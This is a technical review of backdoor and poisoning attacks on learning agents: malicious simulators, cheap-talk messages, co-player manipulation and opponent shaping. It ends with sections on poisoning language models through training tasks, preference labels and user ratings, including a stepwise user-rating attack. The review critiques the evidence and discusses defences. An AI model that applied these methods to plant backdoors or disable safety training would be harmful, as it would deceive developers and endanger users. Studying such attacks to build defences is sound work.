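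The assumption fails wherever the choice of action makes no difference, such as when a robot can take either of two equally long routes. Rathbun and colleagues argue that such states rarely protect the victim, because the random steps will probably continue into states where the choice does matter. More importantly, the theorems, like the SleeperNets proof, cover only optimal policies, and they do not account for the step that a real simulator loses each time it pauses.

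### Results in simulation

Rathbun and colleagues first tested Daze on victims trained with PPO in continuous control tasks. Half Cheetah, Hopper and Reacher are standard MuJoCo tasks, in which the target action sets every motor command to −1 and makes the robot fall over or stop. The researchers built the other two tasks, Intersection and Waiter, in PyBullet. An attack succeeds when every component of the victim's action is within 0.2 of the target. The poisoning rate was 1%. Each cell gives the attack success rate as a percentage, followed by the benign return.

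| Task | Daze | TrojDRL, extended | SleeperNets, extended | Return with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 92.4 / 1,628 | 20.3 / 604 | 3.3 / 1,511 | 1,736 |
| Hopper | 94.1 / 2,322 | 25.6 / 985 | 7.5 / 1,932 | 2,085 |
| Reacher | 98.5 / −5.1 | 65.5 / −15.8 | 0.0 / −5.3 | −5.4 |
| Intersection | 92.3 / 227 | 65.5 / 224 | 99.8 / 159 | 238 |
| Waiter | 93.2 / 393 | 5.4 / 375 | 74.5 / 404 | 441 |

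Daze's benign returns are close to those of unpoisoned agents. The largest drop, 11% on Waiter, is smaller than the variation between training runs.

The comparison with the older attacks is weaker evidence. TrojDRL and SleeperNets were designed for discrete actions, and Rathbun and colleagues extended them by making the false reward depend on the distance between the chosen action and the target. They acknowledge that reward poisoning may need better extensions. An attacker who controlled both the simulator and the rewards could leave the rewards alone and run Daze, so the low scores reflect the methods and are little evidence about the value of reward access. The averages also hide large differences between runs. Extended SleeperNets averaged 74.5% on Waiter with a standard deviation of 49.4 points over five training runs, which suggests that it worked almost perfectly in some runs and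 hardly at all in others.

On Atari games, where the older attacks need no extension, they do about as well as Daze. The poisoning rate here was 0.3%.

| Game | Daze | Q-Incept | TrojDRL | SleeperNets | Return with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | 99.3 / 18,052 | 100 / 17,749 | 88.2 / 17,113 | 100 / 17,194 | 17,322 |
| Frogger | 99.9 / 480 | 99.2 / 438 | 95.7 / 373 | 100 / 477 | 380 |
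| Pacman | 99.4 / 592 | 100 / 457 | 98.6 / 428 | 100 / 525 | 629 |
| Breakout | 97.6 / 466 | 100 / 456 | 98.5 / 495 | 100 / 490 | 477 |

Rathbun and colleagues suggest that Daze's random actions may make the victim more robust, but their claim that Daze greatly outperforms the other attacks on benign return is stronger than their results support. On Breakout, Daze has a lower return than TrojDRL and SleeperNets, and on Frogger it is level with SleeperNets. More importantly, an attacker with no access to rewards comes within three percentage points of attackers who can read and write them.

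The stated poisoning rates count only the steps on which the trigger appears. The dazed steps made up another 0.12% to 0.23% of training on Atari and 0.19% to 2.3% on the continuous tasks. Counting both, the simulator interfered with about 3.3% of all steps on Intersection. Rathbun and colleagues report that higher poisoning rates did not help the older attacks, so the extra interference probably does not explain why Daze performed better.

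Daze does not require the victim to use a particular algorithm either. Against TD3, another algorithm for continuous control, it succeeded at least 99.5% of the time on all three MuJoCo tasks. The researchers attribute this to TD3 estimating the value of each next state, which lets it learn directly that dazed states are bad. DQN was harder to attack on Breakout, where Daze succeeded 74% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.3% and 90% at 1%.

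The MuJoCo results give little indication of what a real trigger would look like, because the trigger in those tests was an extra number that the researchers appended to the robot's state, and no such number would exist outside the simulator. The tests show that a learner picks up the backdoor when it can recognise the trigger perfectly. To exploit the backdoor in a real robot, the attacker would have to make the same signal appear in the robot's readings.

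### From the simulator to real robots

Intersection and Waiter use a trigger that can exist in the real world, a small plus-shaped object in front of the robot's camera. During training, the simulator slightly varied the object's position, size and brightness. For the physical tests, Rathbun and colleagues cut a plus out of foam and hung it from the ceiling.

In Intersection, a wheeled Turtlebot2 has to wait while a second robot crosses a junction, then cross it safely. With the foam plus in view, the poisoned robot accelerated, almost never turned, and drove into the other robot. In one filmed run, it had begun to stop, then saw the trigger and moved off again. In Waiter, a larger Fetch robot carries a ball on a plate to a table three metres away. When the plus was present, the robot spun to the left, hit a wall and dropped the ball. Both robots did their tasks properly when the plus was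 absent.

Rathbun and colleagues believe that these are the first RL backdoors to cause harmful behaviour on real robots. Their evidence, which consists of videos and of speeds recorded over two runs of each task, with and without the trigger, shows that this can happen but not how often. The success rates of 92.3% and 93.2% come from simulation, although the paper's table lists both tasks under real-world environments. The researchers also made the transfer from simulation to real robots easier by building the real and simulated rooms to nearly the same size and surrounding both with plain walls, which a developer could not do for strangers who use the simulator in their own buildings.

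Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, measured how often physical triggers work. They trained policies in a simulator and tested them on a real TurtleBot3 robot. The robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, using a colour camera and a laser scanner that measures distances all around it. The trigger was a printed patch on the floor. An attacker can put a patch in front of the camera but cannot control the laser readings, so the same patch appears alongside many different readings.

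At a poisoning rate of 5%, the older attacks succeeded much less often than they do on Atari. BadRL reached 57.0%, TrojDRL 34.5% and SleeperNets 21.3%. Huang and colleagues' own method reached 83.5%, and its victim still completed 89.1% of normal trips, compared with 91.1% for an unpoisoned robot. The method uses an image-generating network to produce many different patches during training, so that the policy learns to respond to a whole family of them. It also varies their size and brightness to imitate real camera images, and adds them only at the steps that matter most to the learner's update. Each part contributes:

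| Version of the attack | Attack success on the real robot |
|---|---|
| Full method | 83.5% |
| Without the variations in size and brightness | 56.7% |
| Patches at randomly chosen steps | 51.6% |
| One fixed patch | 43.4% |

These figures do not predict how well Daze would work on the same robot. Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who can only add visual triggers to a small share of the training data, but their algorithm also gives the victim's network extra updates that push it directly towards the target action, which a simulator's developer cannot do. The study does show that a trigger can be reliable in simulation and work less than half the time on a real robot, particularly if it is a single fixed pattern. Rathbun and colleagues' robots had only a depth camera, so the foam plus altered the one sensor their policies used.

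The attacker also has to put the trigger in front of the robot, either in person or by sending someone. A developer whose simulator has thousands of users would first have to find out which robots run policies trained in it and then get close to one.

### Defences that need a clean environment

Most defences against RL backdoors look for abnormal behaviour, so the defender needs to know what normal behaviour looks like. The defender usually learns this in a clean environment, in practice a simulator that never shows the trigger. A victim of Daze may not have a clean simulator, because its only simulator is the attacker's.

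State sanitisation, the filter that Q-Incept's adapted trigger evaded, is one such defence. Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, designed it for someone who downloads a finished policy and cannot afford to retrain it. The defender collects observations from a clean environment, finds the directions in which they vary most, and removes everything else from later observations. If the trigger lies outside those directions, it disappears. Bharti and colleagues prove that the filtered policy comes within ε of optimal if the number of clean interactions is of the order of

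D / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²),

where D is the number of dimensions in an observation. The requirement climbs steeply for far-sighted learners. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 10,000.

A malicious simulator undermines this filter by showing the trigger in some of the supposedly clean observations. A pattern of strength m that appears in a share β of them adds a variance of β(1 − β)m² in its own direction, where clean data would have none, so the filter may keep that direction as normal. Even with clean data, the filter removes only triggers that look unusual. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) tested it on Breakout and found that it did not remove a trigger resembling the game's ordinary images.

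Daze poses a further problem for the repair tool BIRD (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023). BIRD relies on the fact that earlier attacks gave the victim high false rewards whenever it obeyed the trigger, so the victim's value network, which estimates future reward, should rate triggered states highly. BIRD searches for the small change to the observations that raises these estimates the most, then adds that change to a clean environment and measures the true reward. If the reward collapses, the change is probably a trigger, and BIRD retrains the policy to ignore it.

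Daze adds no false rewards. At the marked depot, the learner can expect 10 in the idealised version and about 9 in the practical one. Neither is more than it can expect at the unmarked depot, so a search for unusually high values would probably not find the mark. This is an inference from the two designs, since neither paper tested BIRD on Daze, but it suggests that a clean environment alone might not be enough.

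Other defences monitor the policy while it is in use. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) fits a statistical model to recordings of a policy's behaviour in a clean environment, then scores each new step by how unfamiliar its combination of state and action is. In tests on seven games, a triggered step received a higher score than a normal one about 86% of the time. Guo and Huang also show that the score for any kind of step falls towards zero as similar steps accumulate in the recordings. If the recordings came from a simulator running Daze, they would include the trigger followed by the target action, and the model would learn to treat that combination as familiar.

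Rathbun and colleagues conclude that clean data are out of reach because the environment itself is hostile, which is true if the victim has only the simulator. A company that builds robots can also record what their cameras see in its own building, where there is no foam plus. It might not need many recordings. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) describes a filter similar to state sanitisation for programs that manage mobile phone networks, with clean data from a controlled test site. The filter normally used 2,048 clean states but still restored performance fully with only eight. Robot camera images vary far more than these network states, and the filter assumes that the trigger lies outside the directions in which clean data vary. Still, the source of the clean data may matter more than the amount for a defence of this kind.

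### Code inspection and a second simulator

Rathbun and colleagues recommend simulators that are open source or built in-house, so that the victim can read the code. Many simulators deliberately add random disturbances to images and actions so that policies can cope with real-world noise, a practice called domain randomisation. Daze could be mistaken for this, since its trigger might look like a faulty patch in a depth image and its random actions like robustness training. But ordinary disturbances don't need to depend on the action the learner has just chosen, whereas Daze must compare that action with a target, so code that makes this comparison and then overrides the learner deserves suspicion.

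Inspection can still miss the attack. A developer could spread the comparison across a large program or disguise it as a legitimate feature. If the victim installs a ready-built package, the published source code may not be the code that runs. Rathbun and colleagues did not test how well Daze can be hidden, leaving the details to later work.

The victim can also check the simulator's behaviour against its own records. When the learner takes the target action, the tested version of Daze returns the previous state with the trigger removed. A running robot would appear to freeze mid-stride for one step, and a program could search the buffer for such pauses. A developer might disguise the pauses, for instance by repeating the learner's last action, but that would be a different attack from the one tested.

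For a broader check, the victim can replay recorded steps in a second simulator from an unrelated developer, much as it would use a trusted copy to detect altered dynamics. On dazed steps, the robot's movement will not match the command. Two simulators rarely agree exactly about friction and collisions, so the victim should look only for large differences. It should first switch off any advertised randomisation, which also causes mismatches. If large differences remain, the victim can check whether they follow the same mark in the observations. Training runs that use thousands of simulated robots at once produce too much data for a person to review, but a program could check a random sample.

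Running the finished policy in the second simulator reveals very little about the backdoor, because the trigger never appears there. Further training there may not remove the backdoor either, because training without the trigger does not correct the policy's response to it. Training a new policy from scratch in the second simulator would avoid the backdoor, provided that simulator is clean, but the victim would have to repeat the whole training run.

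## Attacks by someone who can only send messages or act in the environment

The owner of a simulator can override the learner's actions, but other participants can only do what the environment's rules allow. In the most restricted case researchers have studied, the attacker adds information to what the learner sees but has no effect on the task.

### Messages that do not affect the task

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Cheap Talk*, looked for the least access with which an attacker can still influence a learner. "Cheap talk" is an economic term for messages that cost nothing to send and do not directly affect anyone's payoff. At every step, the attacker appends a message m, a short list of numbers, to the learner's observation of the state s. Three conditions apply:

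- The message does not affect the dynamics, so the probability of each next state after action a in state s is the same for every m.
- It does not affect the reward, so R(s, m, a) is also the same for every m.
- It follows a fixed rule, m = f(s), with no randomness. The attacker can change the rule only between complete training runs.

The learner still sees the full true state. The attacker also sees the state, but not the learner's actions or network weights, so it cannot react to how training is going. Daze also adds a mark to the learner's observations, but it works by taking control away from the learner, which is not allowed under these conditions.

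### Why a lookup table is immune

Suppose the attacker can paint the depot door red or blue. The depot has only one state, so a fixed rule gives the same colour on every visit. A learner that keeps a table of action values has one row for "depot, red" and another for "depot, blue". If the door is red, the learner uses only the red row, where it learns that A is worth 10 and B is worth 9.5. If the door were blue, it would learn the same values in the blue row. The colour makes no difference as long as both rows start with the same values.

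Lu and colleagues prove this for any number of states and any algorithm that stores a separate entry for each combination of state and message. The attacker's rule always pairs a given state with the same message, so it only determines which entries the learner uses.

The proof covers a training run with a fixed rule. If the attacker repainted the door after training, the learner would use a row it had never updated and would in effect choose at random, earning 7.5 instead of 10. The paper's claim that an attacker cannot influence such a learner "whatsoever" is therefore too strong once training ends, but the attacker could only confuse the learner, because the attacker had no way to write anything useful into the unused row.

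A second proposition covers learners of every kind. A task with messages attached is still an MDP, with longer state descriptions. An algorithm guaranteed to find an optimal policy in any MDP will therefore find one here too and earn as much as it would without the messages, though the attacker may still be able to slow its learning.

Deep RL algorithms have no such guarantee. Each update to a neural network changes its output for many states at once, because the network generalises instead of keeping a separate entry for each state. A simple linear model shows how a message can exploit this. The inputs (1, 0) describe the depot, and (0, 1) describe a second state, a yard. The model predicts a state's value by multiplying each input by a weight and adding the results. The two states have no nonzero input in common, so learning about one doesn't affect the other.

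Now the attacker appends 3 at the depot and −3 at the yard, making the inputs (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, −3). A standard gradient update changes each weight in proportion to its input. An update at the depot therefore changes the depot's value in proportion to 1 + 3 × 3 = 10 and the yard's in proportion to 3 × (−3) = −9, so an update there that raises the depot's value by 1 lowers the yard's by 0.9. The model could still reach the correct values by giving the third input a weight of zero, but until it does, each visit to one state undoes much of what it learned in the other.

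### How the attacker finds its messages

A neural network generates the messages. The attacker improves this network with evolution strategies, a trial-and-error method that only needs a score for each attempt:

1. It makes many copies of the message network, each with small random changes to the weights.
2. For each copy, it trains a new victim from scratch on observations that include that copy's messages.
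3. It scores the copy by the victim's average reward over the entire training run. The lower the reward, the better the score.
4. It moves the original network's weights towards those of the best-scoring copies and repeats the process.

An attacker who wants to control the victim after training develops two message networks together. The first sends messages during training. The second sends them afterwards and also receives the attacker's current goal as an input. The attacker scores the pair by how well the trained victim achieves that goal. The second network has to control each victim without prior training on that victim.

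### What the messages achieved

Lu and colleagues tested the attack on victims trained with PPO in four tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (Cartpole), swinging up a pendulum (Pendulum), moving a robot arm to a target (Reacher), and a simplified version of Breakout. The messages contained 2 to 32 numbers. In all four tasks, victims that received the harmful messages learned much less well than victims that received only zeros. When the researchers reversed the attacker's objective, its messages helped victims learn faster.

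In Cartpole, they compared the updates a victim made from different parts of an episode. Updates from the early steps worked against updates from the late ones when the messages were harmful, much as in the depot and yard example, and supported them when the messages were helpful.

Lu and colleagues also used an existing method, RARL, to build an attacker that keeps adjusting its messages while the victim learns. This attacker had more freedom, since it could change its rule during training and send random messages, but it did less damage. The victim eventually learned to ignore it. They attribute this to the fact that RARL does not account for how the victim's policy will develop over a whole training run.

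They tested control after training on every task except Breakout. The attacker tried to move the cart to a random position, hold the pendulum at a random angle, or make the arm reach for a chosen point. It did nearly as well as a PPO agent that had trained on the same goals and could choose the actions directly. In Reacher, the attacker needed to send messages during training to gain full control. When the victim had trained with random messages instead, even an attacker that could practise on the trained victim could not fully control it. In Pendulum, ten victims trained separately with the attacker's messages all responded to later messages in nearly the same way, which explains how the attacker could control a victim it had never interacted with.

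Each result is an average over 10 victims that all faced the same trained attacker. The experiments therefore show that a successful attacker works reliably on new victims, but they provide less evidence about how reliably the method produces one.

### Millions of practice victims

For Cartpole, the attacker trained 8,192 victims at a time for 1,024 rounds, or about 8.4 million victims in total. This took only two hours on four graphics processors because a Cartpole victim finishes learning after 32 updates. The settings listed for Breakout imply far fewer victims, about 33,000, each making 1,024 updates. If one training run took a day, as it might for a complex robot, 33,000 runs would take a single machine about 90 years.

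As in the adaptive attacks on the dynamics, the attacker needs a copy of the task with suitable rewards to practise on, but here it must also know the learning algorithm. Lu and colleagues tested the messages only on victims with the same algorithm, settings and network design as the practice victims. Xu and colleagues did test their attacks on the dynamics against victims that used different algorithms, and found that the attacks still worked. Lu and colleagues describe their attacker as having "extremely limited access", which is accurate about what it can do to the real victim but leaves out how much it has to know beforehand.

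### Billboards, content tags and market orders

Many learners already receive inputs they don't need, so the victim does not have to set up a special channel for the attacker's messages. Earlier research found that two of Cartpole's four inputs are unnecessary. Lu and colleagues altered those two inputs instead of appending new ones and got similar results.

They suggest three ways outsiders could influence such inputs in practice. The first is an interactive billboard that appears in the background of a self-driving car's training data. For the attack to work as tested, the display would have to change with the car's state, so the billboard would need to track the car's position and speed. A display that sent the same message in every state would give the attacker no influence. The tested messages also arrived at every step, while a car passes a billboard in seconds.

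Tags on content that a recommendation system learns from are easier to write, since anyone who uploads a video can label it, but uploaders can tag only their own items. If users can see the tags, they may also affect what people click on, and the attacker would then be influencing rewards as well. Practising the attack is the harder problem, since the system's algorithm and its records of users' behaviour are usually private, and without them an outsider could not build a good copy of the system to train against.

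The third example, placing orders far from the current market price, fits the theory best. These orders are unlikely to go through, but they appear in the order book that trading programs read. The attacker can see much of the same market data as the victim and can change its orders as the market moves. But other traders may react to the orders, which would affect the dynamics, and a sudden price movement could cause the orders to go through. The attacker would also have to guess how a rival firm trains its program.

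Lu and colleagues point out that the channel doesn't have to be useless, and that an attacker who can alter useful inputs does far more harm. This answers the objection that real messages affect the task, but the attacker still needs victims to practice on.

As a first defence, they recommend using knowledge of the task to remove inputs that outsiders might control. An automatic search for irrelevant inputs could miss the attacker's messages, because each message depends on the state and so carries information about it. Removing an unnecessary channel should barely affect performance. In Pendulum, victims with no message channel did about as well as victims that received zeros as messages. To prevent control after training, the victim can also check for inputs unlike those in its training.

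### Poisoning by a co-player

An attacker who takes part in the task as another player has more influence, because its moves affect what happens. If the co-player follows a fixed policy π₁, the victim in effect faces a single-player environment with the dynamics

T(s, a, s′) = Σ π₁(b | s) · P(s, b, a, s′),

where P gives the probability of reaching s′ after both players' actions and the sum runs over the co-player's actions b. The victim's rewards average out in the same way. By choosing π₁, the attacker changes both the dynamics and the rewards, but only as far as the rules of the game allow.

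In *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023), the attacker imposes a target policy on the victim by changing how the victim's co-player behaves. The attacker looks for the smallest change to the co-player's normal behaviour that makes every near-optimal policy for the victim agree with the target in the states it visits.

In the simplest example, the co-player chooses a or b, and the victim chooses a, b or nothing. The victim earns 1 for matching the co-player, r for doing nothing, and 0 for a mismatch. The co-player normally chooses a, so the victim learns to choose a. The attacker wants the victim to do nothing. If the co-player chooses a with probability q, the victim earns q on average by choosing a and 1 − q by choosing b. The larger of these is at least 0.5, and equals 0.5 only when q = 0.5. The attack can therefore make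 doing nothing better than both alternatives by a margin of ε only if r is at least 0.5 + ε. An attacker who could write rewards would instead raise r to 1 + ε.

In larger games, even finding out whether an attack exists can be hard. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method can solve every case unless P = NP. The problem is hard because the co-player's policy affects both the rewards in each state and how often the victim visits it. If the co-player can't affect which states the victim visits, the attacker can solve the problem efficiently. The hardness result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular victim is safe.

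The researchers tested the attack on a warehouse manager that decides how much stock to buy while the attacker controls customer demand. They also tested it on a pushing game, where the victim tries to reach a goal and the attacker wants it to stop short. Their algorithms found successful attacks that changed the co-player's behaviour less than simpler strategies did. The target policy became harder to impose when the attacker controlled only part of the co-player's behaviour, or when the victim was further from playing optimally. The attacker in the warehouse test sets all the demand, so a single customer of a real warehouse would have much less influence.

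This attacker needs no access to the victim's training. The victim only has to train against the attacker's co-player for long enough to learn a nearly optimal response. But the attacker has to know the task well, because one of the two algorithms requires every reward and transition probability, and the other repeatedly trains a simulated victim.

### BackdooRL needs control of training

In *BACKDOORL*, Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) present a backdoor attack in which the victim starts trying to lose after its opponent stands still for a short time. A malicious developer plants the backdoor, either while training the policy for a customer or in a finished policy that the customer downloads. The opponent's behaviour only triggers it, though Lu and colleagues describe the attack as inserting a backdoor through behaviour in the environment.

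The developer first trains one policy to win and another to lose as quickly as possible. The developer then records games in which the victim's side switches from the winning policy to the losing one after the trigger, and trains a single network to imitate those recordings. The network has memory, so it can keep losing after the opponent starts moving again.

BackdooRL tests its attack on simulated robots that race, block or wrestle each other. The table gives the share of games the victim won and lost; the rest were ties.

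| Game | Won / lost without trigger | Won / lost with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal, four-legged robots | 49.9% / 45.0% | 23.8% / 73.8% |
| Run to Goal, humanoids | 47.1% / 52.2% | 9.9% / 20.8% |
| You Shall Not Pass, humanoids | 49.9% / 50.1% | 17.0% / 83.0% |
| Sumo, humanoids | 28.1% / 29.7% | 10.9% / 34.4% |

The victim won less often in every game, but this did not always help the attacker. In the humanoid race, most triggered games ended in a tie, and the attacker's share of wins fell from 52.2% to 20.8%. Wang and colleagues did not test an unpoisoned robot against an opponent that pauses, so the pause itself may account for some of the change.

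Retraining the victim on 1,000 normal games recovered 6.8 to 15.2 percentage points of its winning rate in three of the games, but lowered it in the humanoid race. Further retraining had almost no effect, probably because the trigger rarely appears in normal play.

The attack solves a practical problem with physical triggers. A player in the same game can show the trigger by moving or standing still, without altering the victim's camera image or placing an object in front of the camera.

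### Opponent shaping

In opponent shaping, one learner deliberately influences how another learns. Research on it began as an attempt to help learners cooperate, but *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) includes one of its methods as a case study.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method known as LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two players' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected returns. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as if the other player would never change. LOLA instead increases

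V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η · ∇V₂.

Here ∇V₂ is the direction in which the other player would change θ₂ to raise its own return, and η is the step size. The shaper accounts for how its own policy affects that step. To calculate this effect, it needs the other player's parameters and rewards. Foerster and colleagues also built a version that estimates the parameters from the other player's behaviour, but it still assumes a particular learning rule and looks only one update ahead.

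*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) removed the need to know the other player's learning rule. Its method, M-FOS, treats that player's whole learning process as a game in which each move is a choice of policy for the next episode, after which the other player updates. M-FOS uses ordinary RL or a genetic algorithm to learn which sequence of policies earns the most reward, repeatedly starting over with a new opponent.

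They tested it on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. The opponent is an ordinary learner.

| Method used by the first player | First player's average | Ordinary learner's average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS | −0.51 | −2.14 |

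The ordinary learner could have guaranteed itself at least −2 by always defecting. M-FOS first copied the learner's moves until the learner cooperated, then alternated between exploiting it and defecting outright, so the learner's updates always lagged behind. M-FOS also beat LOLA, scoring −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09, but only when the researchers trained M-FOS with a genetic algorithm. When they used PPO instead, the two scored almost the same.

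In these small games, M-FOS still had access to the opponent's complete policy. In the Coin Game, where two players collect coins on a grid, it observed only the effects of the opponent's past actions. It scored 44.3 there while its PPO opponent scored −24.6, compared with 4.3 each when two PPO players faced each other.

M-FOS needs less knowledge of the opponent than LOLA but much more practice. *Leading the Pack* (2023) explains that such methods update the shaper only after a series of games in which the other player has been learning. A real victim will not restart its learning thousands of times, so the attacker has to practise on copies. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) finds that the experience needed grows exponentially with the number of states and actions in the game.

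The same approach works on small language models. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two copies of a model with 2 billion parameters to play simple repeated games. One copy, the shaper, steered its opponent into exploitable behaviour in three competitive games while seeing only the most recent moves and a count of earlier outcomes. Each move was a single word or letter, and the opponent updated after every 20 rounds against the same partner.

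A victim can make both co-player poisoning and shaping harder by training with many unrelated partners. Any one attacker then controls a smaller share of the victim's experience, and Mohammadi and colleagues found that target policies are harder to impose under that condition.

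## Poisoning language models through training tasks and user feedback

Commercial language models already learn from the conversations of very large numbers of users, practice tasks that outsiders write, and answers that paid annotators compare. Each of these unrelated contributors usually controls a tiny share of the training data, but in published tests a few hundred examples were enough to change a model's behaviour.

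### The training loop for a language model

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In RL, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it, the company gives the model a prompt, rates the responses it writes, and updates it to make highly rated responses more likely.

| Part of the loop | In a language model | Who can influence it |
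|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt, the conversation so far and the results of any tools | Task authors, users, owners of web pages the model opens |
| Action | An answer, or a call to a tool | The model |
| Dynamics | What a user replies or a tool returns | Users, tool operators |
| Reward | A program's check, a reward model's score or a user's rating | Authors of answer keys, annotators, users |
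| Replay buffer | The stored prompts, answers and scores | The company, unless other people's computers supply the answers |

Many training episodes have only one step, in which the model reads a prompt, writes an answer and receives a score. An attacker then has no dynamics to alter, so it can choose only the model's starting state. It cannot send the model to a worse next state, as the dead-end attack at the depot does.

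In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the tasks have answers that a program can check, such as a number or a piece of code that must pass tests. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, use a common training method for this called GRPO. The model writes several answers to each task, eight in their tests, and the program scores them. The advantage of answer i is

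Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average score) / (standard deviation of the scores).

If two of the eight answers are correct and score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so the update makes the correct answers more likely. If all eight answers get the same score, the model learns nothing from the task.

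No program can check whether an answer is polite or helpful, so companies also train on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt, and the company trains a reward model to give the preferred answer a higher score. The company then trains the language model to produce answers that get high scores from the reward model.

Two newer methods train directly on people's judgements. Let r(y) be the logarithm of the new model's probability of giving answer y divided by the old model's. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes pairs of answers and minimises

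−log σ(β[r(preferred) − r(rejected)]),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and β is a constant. KTO, named after the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, needs only single answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It raises r for the first kind and lowers it for the second. Both methods learn from a fixed collection of answers, so the model does not act during training. Its actions affect later training only if the company releases it, collects new ratings and trains it again.

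### A backdoor from 200 training tasks

The attacker in *Backdoors in RLVR* can add tasks to the training set but cannot change the grading program, the model's answers or the updates. It does not need to know which model the victim is training. Its goal is a backdoor that disables the model's safety training whenever a trigger appears in the prompt.

Guo and colleagues added 200 poisoned tasks to each of three training sets, roughly 2% of each set. The sets contained about 8,000 mathematics problems, 10,000 programming problems and 13,000 science questions. They tested five Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. When the trigger was present, the poisoned models gave harmful answers 60.5% to 76.3% of the time, compared with 10.7% to 25.8% for models trained only on the clean tasks. The average difference was about 54 percentage points, less than the 73% in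 the paper's abstract but still large.

Ordinary tests would have missed the backdoor, because without the trigger the poisoned models scored within one percentage point of the cleanly trained models on safety and within 1.4 points on normal task accuracy. Four existing defences helped only a little, reducing the attack success rate on the smallest Qwen model from 68.9% to between 56.5% and 61.5%. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their trigger is long, which makes it easier for a purpose-built filter to detect.

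The attack worked about equally well when the clean set grew and the number of poisoned tasks stayed the same. But the largest set held about 13,000 tasks, so the result does not show that 200 poisoned tasks would be enough among millions.

This resembles an environment-only attack because the attacker decides only which situations the model meets. In the depot example, the attacker would leave the existing rewards for A and B unchanged and add to the training set some marked depots where the victim's own reward rule gives B a higher reward than A. The learner would still choose A at the ordinary depot but would learn to choose B wherever it saw the mark. The victim's code would have calculated every reward in the buffer correctly.

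The attack still depends on the reward, since the model adopts the harmful behaviour only because the grader rewards it in the poisoned tasks. Unlike the developer of a Daze simulator, the attacker therefore has to know the grading rule well enough to predict what it will reward. Task authors usually know the rule and often supply the answer key. A false key would change the reward calculation even if the grading code stayed the same, so access to tasks can include some access to rewards. This matters to companies that download public task collections or buy training environments from suppliers.

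### Changing the preference data directly

Early research on poisoned preferences assumed a dishonest annotator. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) let this attacker control some of the prompts and choose which of two answers counts as better. The attacker's goal was again a backdoor that disables safety training.

An attacker who supplied only 0.5% of the comparisons reduced the reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer answer from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. Its accuracy on clean comparisons barely changed, even when the attacker's share rose to 10%.

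Passing the backdoor on to the language model was much harder. On models with up to 13 billion parameters, the attacker had to mislabel about 5% of the data, or roughly 2,100 comparisons. Rando and Tramèr attribute this partly to the two stages of RLHF. In the second stage, the language model writes new answers and the reward model scores them, so the annotator can no longer choose or label anything. Even the 5% figure depends on the company reusing the annotator's prompts in that stage. Guo and colleagues also found RLHF harder to backdoor than RLVR or ordinary supervised training.

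An attacker who can edit an existing dataset can choose changes more carefully. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (May 2026) studies an attacker who reverses selected labels, so that the rejected answer in a pair becomes the preferred one. The attacker wants training to produce a target policy with as few reversals as possible.

The analysis covers DPO on a simplified model, in which a list of features describes each answer and a set of weights determines the probabilities. Let Δ be the preferred answer's features minus the rejected answer's, and let z measure how strongly the model already favors the preferred answer. Training on the comparison pushes the weights by βσ(−z)Δ. If the attacker reverses the label, the push becomes −βσ(z)Δ. Since σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1, the reversal changes the push by −βΔ, whatever the current weights are.

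The attacker can therefore calculate the effect of every reversal before training starts. If the model had the target policy's weights, the clean data would push it away from them with total strength G. The attacker needs a set of reversals whose combined effect cancels this push. Each reversal can contribute at most 2β, so the attack needs at least G/(2β) of them. Finding the smallest set is NP-hard in general, and for some datasets and targets no set exists. The paper also gives conditions under which a victim can prove that no attack with a given number of reversals will reach a particular target.

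The researchers tested two search methods on small samples of real preference data. In one test, they reversed 7 of 50 labels, calculated the policy this would produce, and checked whether the methods could work out which labels to reverse. Both found all seven. This confirms the theory, but the researchers chose a target they knew was reachable, and a large language model does not have the fixed features that the proof requires. The attacker also needs to read the entire dataset and change any label in it, which an annotator normally cannot do.

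### Prompts and ratings from an ordinary user

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, study an attacker with much less access, a user of a chatbot who can only send prompts and rate the replies. The user cannot write the replies, see other people's ratings or influence how the company trains. The attack works as follows:

1. The user asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one.
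2. When the model gives the false statement, the user gives it a thumbs-up. When it gives the true one, the user gives it a thumbs-down.
3. The company later trains the model on these ratings along with everyone else's.

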